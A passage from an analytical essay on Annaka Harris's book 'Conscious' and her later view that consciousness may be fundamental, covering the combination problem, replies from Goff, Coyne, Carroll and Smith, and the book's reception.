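It is hard to see how tiny experiences could combine into a single larger one. Chalmers quotes the American psychologist William James, who imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely the men stand together and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. If every particle in a brain has its own tiny experience, a panpsychist has to explain why the result isn't just many separate tiny experiences.

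Harris thinks this difficulty comes from confusing consciousness with a self. Philosophers ask how small subjects could merge into a large one, and she takes "subject" to be another name for the self in its most basic form. If the self is an illusion, there are no subjects to merge. She proposes talking instead about the content of experience at each place in space and time. That content depends on the matter there, and it can spread, shrink or overlap as the arrangement of matter changes.

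Her main illustration is two people whose brains have been joined as thoroughly as the two hemispheres of one brain. In the Nautilus essay, the two people are Harris and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, with whom she had discussed the idea. At first, each has their own memories and fears. As the connection grows, each might feel their experience expanding to include the other's, until both have all of it. Harris compares this to how the content of consciousness changes when people open their eyes or dream that they are someone else. During her pregnancies, she felt new sensations, panic and an obsession with tomatoes, and did not feel like herself, though no separate minds had combined.

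These comparisons leave out the difficulty in the brain example. When someone opens their eyes, one stream of experience gains new content, but Harris and Koch start with two streams. If they end with one, Harris still has to explain how the two became one. If they end with two streams that have exactly the same content, something besides content must make them two. Chalmers makes the general point that someone who denies that there are subjects will presumably still accept that experiences come in bundles or streams, and can then ask how several streams could form a new one.

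### Consciousness as a field

In the Nautilus essay, Harris suggests a way to avoid counting streams. She proposes that consciousness might be a continuous field that is present everywhere, like spacetime. Just as matter curves spacetime, it might shape what the field contains at each place. "Content is divisible, but consciousness isn't," she writes, so the two brains would change the content of a single field and no consciousnesses would have to combine. She then defended the idea in *A Solution to the Combination Problem and the Future of Panpsychism* (2021), a paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* arguing that the notion of a subject comes from the illusion of self.

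A field of consciousness that is everywhere doesn't explain why experience seems to be divided. Harris's experience includes activity in many parts of her brain but nothing from Koch's, though the field would fill the space between them. She answers that the matter in the two brains is isolated, so its content is too. But particles in her brain also interact with the air and her chair, so she would need to say which interactions make content shared. She treats this as a question for future work.

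The comparison with spacetime brings another difficulty. Physicists can detect the curvature of spacetime because it changes how things move. A field of consciousness that also acted on matter should make some measurable difference, but Harris writes in the book that everything would behave "exactly as it already does" if panpsychism were true. She could avoid the conflict by adopting Goff's view that experience is what the known physical fields are in themselves, rather than an additional field.

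### Must experience be for someone?

Goff says in his reply to the physicist Carlo Rovelli that experiences are always for someone. For example, there is something it is like for him to see deep red. Nagel's original definition expresses the same idea with the words "for the organism". Chalmers argues similarly that experiences are properties, and that properties presumably need something to have them.

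Meditation is Harris's best evidence that experiences have no subject, but it shows only that people can have experiences without feeling like a self. Philosophers use "subject" to mean whatever has the experience, whether or not it feels like a self. Someone who says after meditating that their sense of self disappeared is reporting something that happened to them, and remembers it as their own. Harris may still be right that there are no subjects, but the illusion of self doesn't establish that.

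*Panpsychism and Neutral Monism* proposes a different way to avoid combining subjects. It defends the view that the world consists of qualities like those we experience, except that nobody is experiencing them. This removes subjects from the basic level without requiring experience that belongs to nobody. Defenders of the view must instead explain how a brain comes to experience any of these qualities.

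### Qualities and structure

Removing subjects would solve only part of the combination problem, because, as Chalmers points out, qualities must combine too. Physicists recognise only a small number of basic properties, so on a view like Goff's there should be only a few basic kinds of experience. These would somehow have to produce every colour, sound, smell and taste. The structure of experience also needs explaining. A person looking at a blue sky sees a smooth expanse, but the brain activity behind it involves an enormous number of separate cells and particles.

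Harris says that the arrangement of matter determines the content of experience. The atoms in a leaf have the properties of a leaf, but they would have the properties of water if someone rearranged them into water molecules. In the same way, she suggests, each arrangement feels like something different. Chemists can explain why water molecules form a liquid, but nobody can explain why one arrangement of particles feels like seeing blue. Harris herself makes a very similar complaint about people who call consciousness emergent. Panpsychists still have one advantage, since they start with some kind of experience and don't have to derive it from matter that has none.

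In *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, Mendelovici argues that any account of the mind, not just panpsychism, must explain how experiences form a unified whole, how they get their structure and how new kinds of quality arise. If so, these difficulties are a weaker reason to prefer a brain-based explanation than they first appear.

### Goff's reply to Harris

In a direct reply to Harris, Goff called her solution "intriguing" but wasn't yet convinced that it resolves the whole problem. He asked whether the consciousness of a brain can be explained by the consciousness of its particles, in the way that chemistry explains why water is liquid. If it can, Harris has to explain how, and the combination problem returns. If it can't, and the particles already determine everything a person does, the brain's consciousness has no effect on behaviour.

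Goff's example makes the second answer hard for Harris to accept, even though she thinks consciousness is mostly "along for the ride". That answer would mean that the ideas in Goff's mind as he wrote his reply played no part in determining which words he typed. In the book, Harris made almost the same point as Goff when she argued that her own experience must affect what she says about consciousness. She therefore needs the first answer, or some account of how the brain's consciousness can have effects of its own.

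Goff tries to avoid the dilemma by treating subjects and experiences differently. He holds that the experiences of particles explain human experiences, which can then have effects, but that subjects are strongly emergent, meaning that nothing simpler explains them. His theory requires the subjects that Harris rejects and the kind of emergence she finds unsatisfying. She responded to it in an earlier version of her paper, but Goff, who edited the collection, advised her to concentrate on her own position because space was short.

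### Beyond panpsychism, and time

In the notes to her seventh chapter, Harris also discusses a more radical alternative, the "conscious realism" of the American cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman. Hoffman argues that evolution favours perceptions that help animals survive, and that these perceptions don't show the world as it is. He concludes that space, time and matter aren't fundamental, and that reality consists of interacting "conscious agents". Harris calls the work "scientifically rigorous" and promising, but doesn't say that it is correct. Goff objects that evolution also shaped our ability to judge what other people feel, so if Hoffman's reasoning were sound, we would have no good reason to think that someone who cries is sad.

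In the final chapter, Harris asks whether time really flows or only seems to. Her notes cite the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano's book on time and the brain, and an experiment proposed by the physicist John Wheeler. A particle of light enters a device with two possible paths, and the apparatus is set only afterwards, either to measure which path it took or to let the paths interfere like waves. The result matches the later setting, as though that setting had been fixed before the light entered. When Vincent Jacques and colleagues carried out the experiment in 2007, a random number generator chose the setting, so the result is not evidence that a conscious observer affects the outcome.

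Goff has tentatively argued that if time doesn't flow, and past, present and future all exist equally, nothing could both last through time and have ordinary experiences. A person's whole life would be spread out across time, and each ordinary experience would belong to one momentary part of it. He offers this as a reason to doubt that picture of time. Harris could accept the conclusion more easily, since she already denies that a self persists from one moment to the next.

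## How reviewers, scientists and philosophers received the book

Harper printed praise for *Conscious* from the physicists Max Tegmark and Sean Carroll, the neuroscientist Marco Iacoboni, Donald Hoffman and Rebecca Goldstein. Publishers choose which endorsements to print, so these don't show what readers in general thought. Harris also quotes Goldstein in the book and calls Hoffman's work promising. Praising a clear book doesn't require agreeing with it. Carroll, for example, later told his podcast audience that he doesn't think consciousness is a fundamental ingredient of reality.

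Booksellers such as Past Forward describe *Conscious* as a New York Times bestseller, but don't specify which list or week. Press Herald's *The New York Times List of Best Sellers* (2019) gives the list for the week ending 23 June, less than three weeks after publication, and *Conscious* is not among its 15 nonfiction titles. The book may have appeared in another week or on another of the newspaper's lists, but the claim remains unconfirmed. Publishers Weekly's *The On-Sale Calendar June 2019* (2019) lists "50,000 copies" beside the title, which is probably the planned first printing, not a sales figure.

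### Early reviews

Publishers Weekly reviewed the book in February 2019, more than three months before publication. The reviewer called it a "thoughtful examination of a complex subject" and thought that some readers might struggle with the neuroscience but that the book was worth the effort. The reviewer described panpsychism as an old idea in spiritual and metaphysical thought that some physicists had recently embraced, but didn't judge whether it was plausible.

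The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews thought Harris was "on more solid scientific ground" when she discussed meditation and psychedelic drugs than when she discussed panpsychism, which she admits in the book "still carries the stink of the New Age". That seems right, because people can report losing their sense of self and researchers can compare those reports with brain scans, but nobody has comparable evidence that a rock is conscious. The reviewer also liked the material on binding, and thought readers might not accept all of Harris's points but might become less sure that they had a self.

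Maria Popova, who writes The Marginalian, was much more enthusiastic in 2021. She thought Harris had done a "courageous public service" by separating panpsychism from belief in psychic powers. She also accepted Harris's answer to the combination problem, citing in support the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch's remark that the self is "a place of illusion". But Murdoch was making a moral point, that self-absorption stops people seeing others clearly. Someone can accept that point and still think every experience belongs to a subject.

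Popova ends by recalling that Lord Kelvin declared physics complete just before Einstein transformed it. She argues that people often mistake what they can't conceive for what is impossible. This is a reason not to dismiss panpsychism for sounding strange, but it applies equally to other strange ideas, including the many that turned out to be wrong. Popova doesn't mention that Harris was undecided about panpsychism.

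### Jerry Coyne's criticism

The American evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne wrote about the book on two consecutive days in January 2020. In *The weirdness of split-brain experiments*, on his blog Why Evolution Is True, he called it "short but very readable and absorbing", though he had not yet finished the part on panpsychism. He was most interested in the split-brain patients, and described an experiment in which only the right hemisphere receives the word "key". The patient says she saw nothing, because her left hemisphere controls speech, but her left hand then picks out a key by touch. Coyne added the case of a man whose arm waved when doctors stimulated his brain during surgery. The man said he had wanted to wave at a nurse.

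Coyne thought such cases suggest that consciousness only reports what the brain has already done, and he noted that Harris thinks so too. This idea is awkward for an evolutionary biologist, because natural selection can favour a trait only through its effects. If consciousness has no effects, it must be a by-product of something that has them.

Coyne also asked whether split brains count against panpsychism. If consciousness is a property of particles, why would cutting some nerve fibres divide it? He left the question open, but Harris thinks the arrangement of matter determines which contents of experience occur together, and the surgery changes that arrangement. Someone who thinks brains produce consciousness would expect the same result, so these patients don't help us choose between the two views.

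By the next day Coyne had finished the book. In a post on Why Evolution Is True, he called it a good read that suffers from Harris's "unaccountable penchant for panpsychism". He said she gives the same two justifications for it as Philip Goff, that nobody can see how brain processes could produce experience and that scientists can't tell us the intrinsic nature of matter. Most of the post replies to an interview Goff had given to Scientific American, so several of Coyne's objections apply to Harris only through this comparison.

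Coyne called the first justification an argument from ignorance, which he mocked as "the Particle Consciousness of the Gaps". He thinks scientists can find ways to detect consciousness and then study how it arises. Following the philosopher Patricia Churchland, he holds that once they have traced the neural pathways responsible, they will have explained it. He found the second justification "obscurantist", since most physicists don't think their description of particles leaves anything out. Finally, he objected that nobody can test panpsychism. He thought Goff had evaded the interviewer's question about a test, and concluded that people can ignore an untestable claim that supposedly explains everything.

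Coyne is right that Harris uses both justifications, but he doesn't mention in the post that she is split between panpsychism and a brain-based explanation. He evidently wrote a fairer reply in the comments on his earlier post, granting that she has doubts and is less committed than Goff, but objecting that she treats panpsychism as "a pretty plausible hypothesis" when it is a guess without evidence.

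Harris's doubts help answer the charge that she argues from ignorance. She concludes only that panpsychism remains a possible solution, whereas arguing that electrons must have experience because neuroscientists can't explain it would treat a gap in knowledge as proof. Not knowing the answer is a good reason to keep possibilities open, but it does little to show that any one of them is likely. For that, she would need the argument about intrinsic nature to succeed. Coyne's appeal to physicists doesn't refute that argument, because a complete description of how particles behave might still omit what they are.

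Harris had already conceded that everything would behave the same whether or not panpsychism were true. Her best reply to the objection that panpsychism can't be tested is that nobody can test the claim that a rock feels nothing either, so by Coyne's rule we should ignore that claim too. But neuroscientists can test which brain activity accompanies experience in people who are able to report it, and panpsychists have not offered them anything similar to test. This supports Coyne's view that neuroscience is the more promising line of research. It doesn't show that panpsychism is false, and Harris never asks neuroscientists to stop their work.

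A commenter on Coyne's first post complained instead that Harris gives "short shrift" to scientific theories of consciousness. One of the commenter's examples was global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its different systems. Harris could reply that such theories leave the hard problem unsolved. But she presents a brain-based explanation as one of the two options she can't decide between, and readers need to know the best versions of it to weigh it fairly.

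A month later, in *Saturday readings* (2020), Coyne was still puzzled that people "including Annaka Harris and Philip Pullman" found panpsychism alluring. His evidence was that both had endorsed Goff's book. But Harris's endorsement doesn't establish that she agreed with Goff, just as Carroll's endorsement of her book doesn't establish that he agreed with her.

### Harris's view in Kuhn's survey

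Robert Lawrence Kuhn included Harris's view in his survey of theories of consciousness. Closer to Truth's *A. Harris's Panpsychism as Fundamental Field* lists it among the "panpsychisms" and summarises it without assessing whether it is right. The survey collects theories that contradict one another, so its inclusion of her view shows only that Kuhn thought the view distinct enough to describe.

The entry relies less on the book than on Harris's 2020 Nautilus essay, in which she proposed that consciousness might be a field like spacetime. The entry's title attributes a form of panpsychism to her, although the text quotes her as not convinced that panpsychism is correct. She preferred the names "intrinsic nature theory" and "intrinsic field theory".

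### A firmer view in 2025

Harris still had many questions after she finished promoting *Conscious*. A film producer suggested a film, and she began recording conversations with scientists and philosophers to use as models for its dialogue. The recordings became *Lights On*, an audio documentary of about 11 hours that Macmillan published in 2025. In it she asks what would follow for science if consciousness were fundamental. She told Carroll, whom she interviewed, that she wanted someone to talk her out of the idea before she spent more time on it.

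One of Harris's main arguments concerns memory. A person who wakes from an anaesthetic says they weren't conscious, but Harris argues that they can't tell whether they had no experience or had one they don't remember. Similarly, processing in the liver might involve some feeling that never reaches the memories a person can report. This argument weakens the evidence that livers feel nothing, without providing evidence that they feel something.

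Harris also told Carroll that she ran into paradoxes wherever she tried to place the emergence of consciousness in nature. She became convinced, "really against my will", that the most rational answer was for consciousness to go "all the way down". In *Conscious* she had asked why we should draw a line between conscious and non-conscious matter, and she now thinks there is no sensible place for one. Yet in the same interview she said "I haven't become convinced that consciousness is fundamental", and that she could be wrong. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless she means that this view is the best answer available but far from certain.

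She also rejects the label "panpsychist", though she accepts that her view overlaps with panpsychism and may even be a form of it. She told Carroll that the word "panpsychism" sounds New Age and suggests that somebody has already found the solution, whereas she wants scientists to treat the matter as an open question.

Harris went further in *Consciousness is fundamental*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas. She wrote that she had "made the case" in *Conscious* that the brain-based assumption is "likely false". In the book, she had argued only that the assumption lacked good support, and had called herself split between the two explanations. Anyone who reads the essay first could easily think that *Conscious* defends panpsychism.

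The essay repeats her point that awareness comes late. Someone who meets a bear may start running before they are conscious of it, so the feeling of fear can't have started the response. A reader named Bee Levy objected in the comments that if people become aware of the bear only after a lot of brain activity, consciousness looks like a product of that activity. Harris could answer that the delay shows when the bear enters a person's experience, not when experience itself begins. The example would then be equally compatible with her view and the one she is attacking.

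### Carroll's question about physics

Carroll told Harris that the idea of fundamental consciousness "offends me to the very core". He asked her whether it would change the laws of physics, and she said that physical things would still behave as scientists now understand them to. Carroll argued that he is made of atoms that obey those laws, so he would do and say exactly the same things, including everything he says about love and pain, whether or not consciousness is fundamental. Harris replied, "Well, yes and no. I mean, mostly yes."

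This is a more serious problem for her than Coyne's complaint about testing. If people would say the same things either way, nothing they say about their experience can be evidence that consciousness is fundamental. The problem also affects the exception she made in *Conscious*, where she thought it highly unlikely that she would talk about the mystery of consciousness without being conscious. When Carroll asked how experience affects what people report, she said that consciousness "might actually not be causal", but that she didn't know.

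In the interview, Harris raises an idea that could answer this question, though she doesn't use it that way. She wonders whether what physicists describe mathematically might itself be felt experience. Experience would then have the effects that physicists attribute to matter, as it does on Goff's view, and removing it would change how atoms behave. But Carroll would still have no reason to believe this, since his equations work just as well without it.

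Harris answered that a new way of seeing the world can be useful even when it changes no predictions. Knowing that the earth is round rarely affects what she does in a day, but it changes her sense of her place in the universe. She thinks that treating consciousness as fundamental could likewise give physicists new ideas, perhaps about quantum mechanics. Carroll liked this part, since physicists sometimes have two formulations of the same theory that make identical predictions, and one may suggest an extension that the other doesn't. Those formulations are mathematical, however, so physicists can work out where each leads. Harris has no equations, and she said that she had "no idea" where her view would lead.

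She did propose some research. The neuroscientist David Eagleman has worked on giving people new senses, and Harris interviewed participants in a study who had learned to perceive magnetic north. She hopes that people might one day share enough of a plant's way of sensing to form an intuition about whether it is conscious. Such work could be valuable whatever consciousness turns out to be. But a person who sensed the world a little like a plant would still be using a human brain, so their experience wouldn't tell them whether the plant had experiences too. Harris also warns readers about their existing intuitions, so her reliance on new ones is odd, though she accepts that the new ones could never settle the matter.

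Some of Carroll's listeners were less patient than he was. One wrote that scientists should call for a paradigm shift only when they have overwhelming evidence. Another complained that Harris had made no testable predictions and had said little more than "If consciousness is fundamental, that would sure change things." These listeners expected her to defend a theory, whereas the reviewers for Kirkus and Publishers Weekly had mostly treated her as a guide to a puzzle in 2019.

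### Mike Smith's alternative

Mike Smith, who blogs at SelfAwarePatterns, published *Reducing felt experience requires not preemptively dismissing the solutions* in March 2025. He had not listened to *Lights On*, but he concluded from interviews and promotional clips that Harris was "doubling down" on her book's conclusion that consciousness is fundamental and pervasive. *Conscious* does not reach that conclusion, but the mistake is understandable because Harris's own essay also makes the book sound firmer than it was.

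Smith's main criticism is of how Harris starts, and it doesn't depend on what she concluded in 2019. She begins by setting aside complex thought so that she can consider felt experience alone. Smith thinks this removes part of the explanation and so makes experience look impossible to explain. To explain a feeling, he argues, we have to break it down into parts that are not themselves feelings.

Smith uses fear as an example. If an animal always runs from a predator automatically, its running is no evidence that it is afraid. But an animal that can also hold back, perhaps because there is food nearby and it judges the risk worth taking, must register its impulse to run and use that information to decide what to do. He thinks fear is the registering of that impulse. This would explain why feelings evolved, since they help an animal choose when to override a reflex. It would also rule out feelings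 in plants, thermostats and very simple animals, none of which reason about their impulses.

One reader objected that we can imagine a system that overrides its reflexes and feels nothing, so the hard problem remains. Smith asked what we would have to add to such a system before we could call its state fear. If the addition made no difference to what the animal does, he said, nobody could show that it was there. He also said he had never felt the intuition behind the hard problem, and he cited surveys suggesting that it is widespread but not universal. The surveys can't establish whether the intuition is correct, but they count against treating the hard problem as obvious to anyone who thinks about their own experience.

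Smith's account works better for fear than for the simpler experiences that interest Harris. A person looking at a blue wall may have no impulse to override, but there is still something it is like to see the blue. Smith would need a different explanation for that, or a reason to think that seeing blue also involves some impulse to act.

He also complains that Harris wonders whether a vine feels anything as it grows but doesn't seem to ask the same about a robot vacuum cleaner. But she told Carroll that if consciousness is fundamental, computers must involve experience too, though probably of a kind that people wouldn't recognise. She said even an abacus would contain countless tiny experiences, though she wouldn't expect the abacus as a whole to have one.
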